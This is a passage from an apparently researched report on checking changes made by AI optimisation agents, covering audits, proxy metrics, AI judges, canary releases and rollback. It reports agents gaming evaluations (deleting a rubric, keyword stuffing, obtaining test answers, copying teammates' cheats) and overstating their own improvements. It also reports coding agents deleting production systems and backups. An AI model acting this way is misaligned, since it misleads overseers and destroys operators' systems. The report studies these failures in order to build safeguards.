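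The test also holds the workload and the type of machine fixed, so a configuration could pass on all 10 machines and still fail next month because customers send different queries. Software updates can also cause problems. *StorageXTuner* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier tuning system based on a language model worked with version 8.8.1 of the RocksDB database but failed with version 5.7.1.

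### Small changes to each setting

A sensitivity check involves moving each setting slightly to find cliffs, where a small change makes the gain drop sharply. Suppose the best value for the weight on comments in a feed is 3.0, with a gain of 0.40%. If the gains at 2.9 and 3.1 are 0.38% and 0.39%, the exact value hardly matters. But if the gain at 2.9 is −0.30%, a small shift in how people comment might have the same effect as moving the weight. A configuration with a slightly smaller gain and no cliff nearby would be safer. The same check works for policies, by moving the cut-off between user groups from the 75th percentile to the 70th and then to the 80th.

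The winning configuration's original score is a poor reference point because it includes the luck that helped the configuration come first. New tests of its neighbours don't include that luck, so the neighbours will tend to look worse even if the setting has no effect. The company needs to rerun the winner alongside them.

Changing one setting at a time takes few runs but can miss harmful combinations. Sortify, Shopee's ranking agent, has seven weights, so moving each one up and down takes 14 runs, while testing every combination of low, current and high values would take 2,187. In the PostgreSQL failures, Freischuetz and colleagues traced the instability to several on/off switches that control how the database runs queries, but the combination responsible differed from one configuration to the next. An audit also can't change a switch slightly, because it is either on or off.

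The size of the step also matters. One of Sortify's weights varied more than fourfold in about a day, so a check that moved it by 0.1 would cover very little of the weight's range in production.

### Tests on later periods

An auditor can check whether a configuration lasts by choosing it with data from one period and testing it on the next. A single split can mislead, because the later period may be unusual. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses many splits instead. It deals with trading strategies, which investors often choose by simulating how each would have performed in the past.

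One method for calculating the probability of backtest overfitting cuts the record into equal slices of time and considers every way of choosing half of them. For each choice, it finds the strategy that performs best on the chosen half and ranks that strategy against the others on the remaining half. The probability is the share of choices in which that strategy ranks below the median.

The next table applies this to four configurations of a feed, with gains in arbitrary units.

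| Configuration | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has the highest total. There are six ways to choose two of the four quarters. In the three that include Quarter 1, A has the highest total but ranks third of four in the remaining quarters, below the median. In the other three, B has the highest total and ranks second in the remaining quarters. The probability of backtest overfitting is therefore 3/6, or 50%. A's lead depends on one exceptional quarter, and B is probably the better choice.

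Bailey and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, so that no strategy could really work. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The best had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 1.27, and a standard test gave less than a 1% chance that its true value was below zero. With 16 slices, the number they recommend for most cases, there are 12,870 splits. The probability of overfitting was 55%, and the chosen rule had a negative Sharpe ratio on the other half in about 53% of splits. They then added a real pattern by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, so that measure alone would hardly have separated the two cases, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

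The result describes the process of choosing, so a high value doesn't prove that the winner is bad. If all the candidates are about equally good, the winner will often fall below the median by chance. The calculation also needs every candidate the search seriously tried, because leaving out the failures makes the process look better than it was.

For guided searches like those an optimisation agent runs, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each search, and they warn against using the probability of overfitting to steer the search. Even then, neither half of the year is new data if the agent had access to the whole year while designing candidates. A stricter test would rerun the agent's entire search on each half.

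In an A/B test, unlike in trading, the same people usually appear in every time slice. If the treated group happens to contain unusually keen viewers, a useless policy will look good in both January and June. Splitting the data by time cannot detect this chance difference between the groups, so the company should split the users as well. GEARS's one-month backtest has the same limitation if it followed the people in the original experiment.

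No split of the data can include an event that happened after the data ended. Bailey and colleagues point out that a strategy can fit one market regime and pass the test because the entire record comes from that regime. A feed's record might end just before a rival service launches.

### Subgroup checks

A company can also compare the effect across countries, devices or levels of experience. A gain that appears in many groups is more likely to last if the mix of users changes.

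Requiring a gain in every group is far too strict because of noise. Suppose a change has the same true effect on everyone and the overall gain is three standard errors above zero. If users are split into 20 equal groups, the standard error in each group is about 4.5 times as large, so the true gain is only 0.67 standard errors. About five of the 20 groups will show a loss by chance, and the change has only a 0.3% chance of showing a gain in all of them. It makes more sense to test whether the groups differ by more than noise would explain, or to choose a few important groups in advance and test them with enough users.

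When groups of users do respond differently, the company can estimate how a shift in its audience would alter a change's average effect. Suppose a change raises viewing by 0.3% among established users and lowers it by 0.1% among new ones. With 20% new users, the average gain is 0.22%. With 40% it is 0.14%, and above 75% the change lowers average viewing. This assumes that next year's new users will react like this year's, which may be wrong if the service is expanding into a new country. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments also over-represent very active users and may miss people who don't visit during the test.

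A pass on any of these audits covers only the variation the audit sampled. Freischuetz and colleagues ran the same memory test on one virtual machine for 68 weeks and on more than 10,000 short-lived ones over the same period. Only the tests on many machines captured the differences between machines, and if those tests had been run only briefly, they would have missed changes over the 68 weeks. An audit's record should therefore include what varied and by how much. If a policy has passed only on summer data, the company should test it again in winter.

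## When the measure itself is wrong

A gain can be large, statistically significant and stable for years on a metric that doesn't measure what the company wants. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone starts optimising it. For example, minutes watched may track satisfaction well until an agent learns to raise them with cliffhangers.

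The measure can be wrong because the proxy diverges from the outcome, the code or labels behind the score contain errors, or the agent cheats.

### YouTube's changes to the reward

Training error can't show whether a new reward has improved YouTube's recommendations, because the reward is what the ranking model learns to predict. In the extreme case, if the reward were 1 for every video, the model's error would fall to zero, but its predictions wouldn't distinguish good videos from bad ones.

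Wang and colleagues use a "reward persona", a language model with its own instructions and tools, to rewrite the reward. It first searches user logs for patterns, for example that people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward, trains a model on it and calculates a proxy such as the correlation between the model's scores and long watches.

The next table shows the idea with four videos.

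| | Video A | Video B | Video C | Video D | Correlation with long watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long watch? | Yes | Yes | No | No | |
| Score from the old reward's model | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Score from the new reward's model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The two models use different scales, but correlation does not depend on scale, so the comparison is fair. It still relies on a proxy, so a reward that counted only long watches would probably score very well, even if people regretted the time they spent watching.

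YouTube therefore runs live experiments on the best candidates and judges them by its outcome metrics. One successful reward multiplied the old formula by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. It raised the metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17% (95% interval 0.13% to 0.22%) and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%). In another case, the agents tuned four numbers in the reward using live tests and no offline measure. In two weeks they found values that improved both metrics, something engineers had failed to do in several months.

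Wang and colleagues don't name the outcome metrics, so outsiders can't tell how much of these gains is satisfaction and how much is just more viewing. A gain on a local metric also may not carry over to the whole site. One change to the model's structure raised the local metric by 0.12% but had no clear effect on the YouTube-wide metric (−0.02%, interval −0.05% to +0.01%). Some of the local gain may have come from viewing that would otherwise have happened elsewhere on the site.

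### A deleted rubric and a wrong label

The code that computes a metric can be wrong even when the metric is well chosen. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running agents that rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one early prototype, a language model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

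The optimiser proposed replacing the judge's rubric, the text that explains how to rate, with a placeholder. The judge then produced ordinary prose with no ratings, so the program that read its answers filled in a 3 for every quality. A flat 3 was closer to the experts' average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection gate promoted the broken prompt.

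When judges are scored by average error, a useless judge can beat a useful one. Suppose experts rate five programs 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, while a judge rates them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them correctly, but its average error is 1.0, whereas rating everything 3 gives an average error of 0.6. Comparing every candidate with a constant answer easily reveals this problem. In Wahi's case, it would have shown that the original judge was already doing worse than a constant 3.

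Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the broken prompt, but also counts the incident as a rejection by the automatic checks.

In the second case, a program turned contract reviewers' feedback into labels for a test set. It labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly pointed this out, but the agreement was labelled compliant, so the test counted a false alarm. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

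Both failures began when a program replaced missing data with a harmless-looking default. AutoLR does not count missing results as compliance, and the same rule would be just as useful for labels and ratings.

### Why a search finds measurement errors

An agent keeps the changes with the highest scores, and a change can score highly because it helps or because the measure overstates its benefit. If a company picked changes at random instead, errors in the measure would often cancel out, because it would overstate the benefit of some changes and understate that of others.

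Suppose an agent tries 200 changes whose true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05%, and measurement errors vary by the same amount. The errors average about zero across all 200 changes, but the highest measured gain will be about 0.19%, and on average half of that is error. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the true gains, on average nine-tenths of the highest measured gain is error.

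The arithmetic is the same as for the winner's curse, but a confirmation experiment doesn't help if the error is systematic. While a lucky group of users won't be lucky again next month, a prompt that produces no ratings will get a 3 for everything however often the company tests it.

The search can also make the error larger by building on its earlier successes. In another of Wahi's loops, an AI judge checked whether an agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers, and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser had the agent wrap each explanation in standard text full of these words. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts. Nobody had told the optimiser about the keywords, but adding them was easier than improving the explanations.

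This problem probably gets worse as a system matures, because the easy improvements run out while the faults in the measure remain. It doesn't affect every run, though. Wahi came across these failures while working on other things and can't say how common they are. In the run with the largest test set, none of the safeguards had to intervene.

### AI judges as gates

Companies use language models as judges when no simple program can make the assessment, such as whether an explanation is sound. These judges can err consistently in one direction. Wahi's judge gave a piece of software 4 out of 5 for robustness, praising its conventional style, although the software leaked memory until it crashed. A human expert gave it 1. An optimiser scored by this judge would gain more from tidying names than from fixing the leak.

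Wahi tried four rewrites of the judge's rubric, and none increased its agreement with the reference ratings. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its rating raised exact agreement from the original 46.3% to 51.9%, but this was a single run on 54 pieces of software, and the gain was three matches, from 25 to 28. Only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came from human engineers. The other 39 came from another model, which Wahi had tuned to agree with the engineers.

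A pilot experiment from July 2026 tested AI judges as gates more directly. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a small website and asked it to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features of the site, such as the size of the page and the number of steps in the form. The agent had no access to the simulator. In each run it proposed six changes, and one of three gates decided which to keep:

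- The first gate trusted the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- The second was a stronger model that read the site's files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject changes by default, and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
- The third used the simulator and accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

Park and Choi ran each version three times, which makes 18 proposed changes per gate. The published rates correspond to these counts:

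| Gate | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes with no gain | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| AI judge | 9 | 4 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0, by design | 113.0 |

The sites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed that all 54 changes were improvements, but 56% of them brought no gain. In one run, the gate recorded six improvements in a row. The first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps from the form and rewriting the landing page. The agent then followed common marketing advice by adding customer praise and a second email box, and sign-ups fell to 91.

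The AI judge did better than the agent's own claims, but four of the nine changes it accepted (44%) made things worse, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements. It accepted a redesigned banner that lost 23 sign-ups because it made the page larger. These counts are too small to give a reliable error rate. Even if the nine accepted changes were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 79%.

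Park and Choi conclude that the judge failed because it had no access to the outcome, not because it was a poor judge. They support this with a second task, where success meant meeting five written requirements, including a form with exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes there. This is a useful control, but a short program could also have checked those requirements, so it doesn't show that the judge is reliable on tasks where a company would need one. The simulator is also invented, and the judge's advice might have worked better with real people, who may care less about page size than the simulator assumes.

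### How often agents cheat

An agent games a test when it satisfies the check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often of the 20 models, in 62.8% of runs, as the French technology site Developpez.com reported in *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*.

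If these rates applied to an optimisation agent making 100 proposals a week, the best model would cheat about once a week and the worst about 63 times. The rates may not apply, because a scenario designed to measure cheating can offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than a company's own test system. But the range is wide enough that a company should measure cheating again whenever it changes the model behind an agent. Even switching between two models from the same developer could increase the cheating rate several times.

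Agents also copy cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection was only a partial deterrent, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat.

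This is a problem for optimisation agents that share a log of past experiments, as YouTube's do. The log should record that a candidate was disqualified, but it is probably safer to leave out how it got its score.

### What the safeguards leave open

Four common safeguards are evaluation code that the agent can't edit, held-out cases, fixed rules that override an AI judge, and a separate measure of the outcome. The next table gives a rough judgement of which failures each would catch.

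| Failure | Locked evaluation code | Held-out cases | Fixed rules | Separate outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits the scoring code | Yes | No | Yes, if a rule forbids it | Yes |
| Missing ratings become 3s | No | No | Yes, if a rule requires ratings | Yes |
| Wrong label on the tax clauses | No | No, if the same program made the labels | Only if a rule protects the tax clauses | Yes |
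| Explanations full of keywords | No | No, if the same judge scores them | Only if a rule limits the wording | Yes |

Locking the evaluation code stops the agent from changing how it is scored, but it also preserves any fault already in the code. Wahi's optimiser didn't need to change the program that filled in the 3s. Faulty scoring code can also underrate a good change. In another case, a prompt change made an agent return correct answers in a different format, which crashed the scoring script and could have given the change a score of zero.

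Engineers therefore need a way to repair locked evaluation code. After a repair, they should score the baseline again, because results from the old and new versions aren't comparable. They should also retest changes that the faulty version accepted.

Held-out cases are useful for exposing overfitting to particular examples, but much less useful for detecting a faulty measure, because the fault usually affects them too. For example, the broken prompt would also have received a 3 for every held-out program.

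Held-out tasks also stop being held out once the agent trains on them. In Wang and colleagues' study of agents for computer tasks, GEPA's second round of optimisation included the new tasks. Its pass rate on the combined set rose to 72.7%, but its prompt nearly doubled in length, to 195 lines, so some of the gain may again be specific to those tasks.

Wahi's best evidence from held-out cases comes from a set of 100 contracts, of which the optimiser used 81 and the other 19 were held back. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 contracts and by 10.5 points, or two contracts, on the 19. Most of Wahi's other test sets have fewer than 20 cases, and every pass rate comes from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged set typically moved the result by up to one case, which is about six points in a set of 17. Wahi's system keeps any change that doesn't lower the measured pass rate, so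 it could easily keep one that makes real performance slightly worse.

An advantage of fixed rules is that an agent's arguments can't change their result. Wahi's current system runs four such checks on every proposed prompt before an AI reviewer reads it. They limit the number of edits and the number of new examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still asks for the same output format. The reviewer can't overrule a failed check. If the prompt passes the checks and the reviewer approves it, the system applies the change, reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate drops.

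Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Wahi describes each as a corrupted or harmful promotion that didn't happen, which seems too generous. Two were proposals with more examples than the checks allowed, from an optimiser whose instructions set a higher limit. Another was the deleted rubric. The six reversals are the most informative because the AI reviewer had approved all six changes, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer could judge the wording of a change but not its effect, so the retest was the more important check.

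A rule catches only the problems its author anticipated. Wahi's scan for forbidden instructions searches for known phrases and would miss unfamiliar wording. One way around this is to plant a test case that no agent can pass without cheating. Wahi discovered this by accident when some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a set containing a badly written, impossible case. The agents had obtained the answers, and without them the pass rate was 68.1%. A perfect score now triggers an investigation, but an agent that cheated on only some cases could still go undetected.

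*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a similar approach, planting shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni's reason is that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. The method gives a dependable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but less information about shortcuts that nobody planted.

A separate outcome measure is the most general safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the fault. In Park and Choi's pilot, the sites ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups when the gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected" to the agent, close to the 113.0 when it returned full results. A company could therefore keep the details of its outcome data from the agent, which would also reduce overfitting. Each average comes from three runs, so the pilot could have missed a moderate difference.

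The outcome measure can be wrong. In one run, the agent removed the step that asked people to verify their email address. The AI judge rejected the change because it would only bring in unverified sign-ups, but the simulator recorded seven more sign-ups, so the change counted as an improvement. On a real website the judge might well have been right, since some of the new accounts would have had mistyped or fake addresses. Counting people who are still active a month later would be a better measure, but each decision would take a month.

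YouTube has a similar problem. Its agents use the results of live tests to choose the next candidates, so over time they optimise the outcome metrics as well as the proxies. Survey answers could provide an independent check on satisfaction, but they can also go into the reward. To keep the check independent, YouTube would have to leave some survey questions out of both the reward and the agents' log.

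## Staged release and rollback

Some bad changes pass every earlier gate, and a staged release is a chance to catch them before they reach everyone. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to the old configuration.

### From a shadow run to full release

Suppose an agent has proposed new ranking weights for a video service that a million different people visit each day. A careful release has five steps:

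1. In a shadow run, the service sends copies of real requests to the new configuration and discards the answers. Users still get the old feed, but engineers can see whether the new configuration crashes, how long it takes and how much its rankings differ.
2. In a canary release, a random 1% of users get the new feed.
3. Software compares them with a control group of the same size on the old configuration over the same hours. A comparison with yesterday would mix the effect of the change with the effect of, say, a big football match.
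4. A stop rule, which the company writes before the release, fixes the metrics, the thresholds and how often the software checks them.
5. If a metric crosses its threshold, the software rolls back. Otherwise it widens the release, and the checks continue.

A shadow run can't show how people react, because nobody sees the new feed. It can also do harm if engineers forget to disconnect its outputs, for example if a shadow copy of a notification system sends notifications to users.

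AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published a design in 2026 in which agents run almost the whole process of changing an online shop. An agent proposes a change, and a coding tool writes it behind a feature flag, a switch that controls which version each user gets while the software is running. An experiment on 10% of traffic tests whether the change improves a business metric. If it does, software from the company LaunchDarkly releases the new version to 20%, 30%, 40% and eventually all users. Throughout the rollout, the software checks for harm to metrics such as the error rate and can flip the flag back within seconds. Nobody may choose the error rate as the agent's goal, so at least one safety metric stays separate from the metric the agent is optimising.

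### What a canary can detect

The approximate number of users needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the normal conversion rate (the share of users who buy something, for example) and *d* is the fall to be detected. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If 5% of users normally convert, a 5% relative fall takes the rate to 4.75%, so *d* is 0.0025 and *n* is about 120,000.

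The next table applies the formula to a 1% canary that gets 10,000 new users a day.

| Relative fall in conversions | Users needed per group | Time for a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 3 hours |
| 20% | 7,500 | 18 hours |
| 5% | 120,000 | 12 days |
| 1% | 3 million | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 300 million | 82 years |

Technical faults show up even faster. Detecting a rise in errors from 0.1% to 1% of requests takes about 1,100 requests per group. If each user makes 20 requests a day, the canary collects that many in about eight minutes.

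A canary release can't reliably detect small losses. With 120,000 users in each group, a change that lowers conversions by 0.1% sets off the alarm 2.8% of the time, while a harmless change does so 2.5% of the time. Using the other 99% of users as the control group would roughly halve the number of users needed in the canary, but the test would still take 41 years. Companies need large A/B tests and long-term holdback groups to find slow losses.

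The main benefit of a canary is limiting the damage while the software collects evidence. In the 18 hours needed to detect a 20% fall, a 1% canary loses about 75 purchases, while a full release would lose about 7,500. But as Lonkar points out, a canary can't correct an earlier invalid statistical comparison.

### Delays, shared resources and full load

Some harms appear only after the canary ends. If extra notifications bring people back this week but lead some of them to turn notifications off next month, a 12-day canary will record mostly the gain.

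As with holdback groups, the canary group and the other users can also affect each other. Experimenters call this interference. Suppose advertisers on the video service always spend their fixed daily budgets, and a new configuration uses them up faster. The canary group brings in 10% more advertising revenue, but the extra money would otherwise have been spent on other users. A 1% canary shifts only 0.1% of the total, too little for anyone to notice. At full release, the gain disappears because the budgets haven't grown.

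Interference can also hide harm. Suppose the new configuration makes three times as many database queries per user, and the database can handle 150% of its normal load. A 1% canary raises the load to 102%, and a 20% stage raises it to 140%. The database reaches its limit at 25% of traffic, so a release that goes from 20% to 50% will overload it. Both groups use the same database and slow down together, so a comparison between them may not reveal the overload. The company would have to monitor the database directly, or count queries per user, where the threefold increase is visible from the first stage.

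### Three outages that began with configuration

A staged release protects users only from changes that go through it. In 2025, three large outages began with automated configuration or data that spread before checks could catch it. Optimisation agents did not cause these outages, but the outages show how configuration can escape checks built for code. The companies published detailed accounts: Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata copied in full into *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025); AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*; and a post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites.

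| | Google Cloud, June | AWS, October | Cloudflare, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New quota settings had blank fields | A delayed program applied an old list of network addresses | A generated file was too big for the software that read it |
| Missing or bypassed gate | Staged release of the settings, and a feature flag on the new code | A check, at the moment of writing, that the list was still current | Staged release of the file, and a size check before it went out |
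| Speed of spread | Worldwide within seconds | Immediate, across one region | Rapid, across the whole network, with a new file every five minutes |
| Recovery | 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code everywhere, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in a large region | About 3 hours for the database service, 14.5 hours in total | About 3 hours for most traffic, 5 hours 38 minutes in total |

Google had released the faulty code region by region two weeks before the outage. The faulty part ran only when certain settings were present, and they were absent during the rollout. Waiting longer at each stage would not have helped, because a canary release can't test code that doesn't run. When the settings arrived, the database copied them to every region and the code crashed everywhere. If Google had released the settings one region at a time, it would probably have found the fault in the first region.

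Bad timing caused the AWS failure. Three copies of a program apply lists of addresses that tell other software where to find DynamoDB, a database service. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the current one. One copy made this check and was then delayed. Another applied a newer list and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the clean-up deleted, leaving DynamoDB's main entry with no addresses. Engineers had to repair this because the automation couldn't.

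An optimisation agent could easily release a candidate that it tested against an outdated baseline. For example, it might test the candidate against Monday's baseline and release it on Thursday, although another agent changed the baseline on Wednesday. The release software should therefore check, at the moment it writes the new configuration, that the current configuration is still the one the candidate beat.

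At Cloudflare, the oversized file listed the inputs to a model that detects bots. The model normally used about 60 inputs, and the software had room for 200. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which pushed the list past 200 and crashed the software. An automated test detected the problem within about three minutes, but engineers did not stop the bad files until almost three hours later.

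Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, which contributed to the delay. New files from the updated parts were bad while others were fine, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack. If Cloudflare had sent each file to a few machines first, only those machines would have failed, which would have pointed to the file.

Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every visitor got a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would therefore have blocked many real people. A canary on the older version that tracked only crashes and errors would have passed the bad file.

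By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors them and can reverse them automatically, as it already did for code. If the software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one. For one service, Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first, which protects paying customers. But free customers aren't a random sample, so comparing the two groups would not give an unbiased estimate of a change's effect.

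These cases matter for optimisation agents because they mostly change settings. Sortify, for example, publishes new settings several times a day. A company can test its own release path by deliberately publishing a harmless but invalid setting and checking whether it stops at the canary.

### Incidents involving AI agents

The closest public case to an agent breaking production with its own change is disputed. In December 2025, AWS's spending tracker, Cost Explorer, went down in one region. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays a Financial Times report in which anonymous Amazon employees said the company's coding agent, Kiro, was working autonomously and decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and says the same thing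 could have happened with any developer tool.

Both accounts may be right. The agent could have chosen a destructive fix, and the misconfigured role could have allowed it. Either way, Kiro was reportedly fixing a problem rather than searching for better settings.

AI played a less direct part in other outages. After a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed wrong advice an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting.

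In November 2026, a wave of outages hit banks, airlines and government systems in the United States. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the patches IT teams rushed out to fix security flaws uncovered by AI caused system failures. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Releasing many changes together also makes a canary release less useful, because a bad result doesn't show which change to reverse.

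None of these cases shows an optimisation agent breaking a live system with its own settings. The gates may be working, or companies may not publish such failures. A configuration that slowly makes a feed worse would also be much less visible than an outage.

### When automatic rollback reacts to noise

AWS tested automatic rollback by simulating a burst of errors during a release in an online shop with only simulated customers. LaunchDarkly's software reversed the change. The results screen shows an error rate of 0.507% for the new version and 0.498% for the old one, with about 500 users on each. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take almost 10 million users per group. If these figures triggered the rollback, the software reacted to noise, but the screen may not show the figures it used.

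The agent then read the rollback record and proposed a revised version of its change, apparently in response to a fault that engineers had simulated. AWS writes that this version avoided "the latency regression", although the simulated fault was in the error rate.

The revised version passed with 821 users, against 864 on the old version. Detecting even a doubling of a 0.5% error rate takes about 4,700 users per group, so the pass was weak evidence that errors hadn't increased.

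False alarms become more likely as the number of checks grows, just as false passes do in a long search. If the software tests 20 unrelated metrics on new data at each of four stages, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm per test, a harmless change has an 87% chance of setting off at least one. Allowing only one false alarm in 10,000 tests would bring this below 1%, but the canary would need about 2.7 times as many users to detect the same loss. The stricter threshold is usually worth the extra users, because detecting a 50% fall in conversions would still take only about 3,200 users instead of 1,200, and the canary could not detect a 0.1% fall at either threshold.

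Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates. The software blogger paddo notes in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that the payments company Stripe automatically rolled back 1,100 of 5,978 releases (18%) in a year, but never said how many were false alarms. The checks may have caught many faults, or they may have been too sensitive.

An agent can also get a harmful change past a canary by resubmitting it. If the canary catches the change 80% of the time and the agent submits it three times with trivial edits, there is a 49% chance that at least one version gets through. The release software should treat near-identical submissions as one change and require stronger evidence after a rollback.

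*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes letting a language model judge a canary and roll it back without approval if the model's stated confidence is above 0.8. The paper's sample code checks the model's confidence before the hard limits, so if its confidence is too low, a canary that has broken a hard limit stays live until a person responds. Checking the limits first would fix this. The proposal also forbids automatic scaling or rollback when alerts are noisy, which avoids reacting to false alarms but could leave a bad change running.

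During a canary, rolling back is usually the safer choice when the evidence is unclear, because a false alarm only delays the release. Automatic reactions across a whole live system can do more damage. During the AWS outage, automated health checks failed on working machines because their network settings had not fully arrived. The automation repeatedly removed these machines from service and restored them when the next check passed. Customers' connection errors stopped after engineers turned off part of the automation. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the automation can remove. A company that lets software reverse an agent's changes could similarly limit how many it may reverse in an hour without human review.

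### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback restores the configuration, but not everything the configuration affected. Suppose a bad setting sends too many notifications to 50,000 people, and 0.5% of them turn notifications off for good. After the rollback, the service sends the right number again, but it can no longer notify those 250 people. If people bought something because of a wrong price or a misleading recommendation, the company has to arrange refunds separately.

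A bad configuration also affects training data. If a recommender retrains every day on the last 30 days of behaviour, a bad policy that runs for three days at full traffic supplies about 10% of the data, and some of that data stays in the training set for almost a month after the rollback. A canary with 1% of traffic would supply only 0.1% over the same three days. Engineers can remove the affected records if the logs show which configuration each user had, so the service should start recording this before the first release.

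Rollback sometimes fails because the old configuration no longer works. As paddo points out, switching a feature off doesn't help if the old version needs a database column that the new version deleted. With agents, later changes may also depend on the bad one. If change 3 turns out to be harmful after an agent has added changes 4 to 10, going back to the state after change 2 also loses the seven later changes. Removing only change 3 creates a combination nobody has tested.

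Engineers can still have a lot of work to do after they stop a faulty change, as an outage at Cloudflare in February 2026 shows. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that was meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. The task was part of Cloudflare's programme to make configuration changes safer, but because of a bug, it requested all the blocks and started deleting them.

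The task worked through the blocks one after another, and when engineers stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306. Stopping it didn't restore the withdrawn blocks. Some customers could restore their own, but the task had also removed the settings for about 300 blocks, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again. According to the published timeline, the last customers regained service more than four hours after the task stopped. Cloudflare plans to take snapshots of this data so that it can restore an earlier state quickly.

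Copies are useful only if the agent can't delete them too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a rental management platform, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and every backup. The outage lasted 30 hours. An optimisation agent should therefore have no permission to change or delete backups, old configurations or logs.

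A rollback can also overload the system it is meant to restore. When Google switched off the faulty code, so many programs restarted at once in a large region that they overwhelmed the database they all read from. After DynamoDB recovered at AWS, the system that manages physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks timed out and rejoined the queue faster than it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers spent almost two hours trying various fixes before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. Companies should therefore practise rollbacks under realistic load and, when the fault allows it, restore traffic in stages.

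## What a human approver adds, and where companies keep one

Human approval is a named person's decision that a proposed change may go live. A change can need this approval even after passing every automated gate. Approval takes time, and an approver who only rereads the gates' results adds nothing, so a company needs a good reason to keep an approver.

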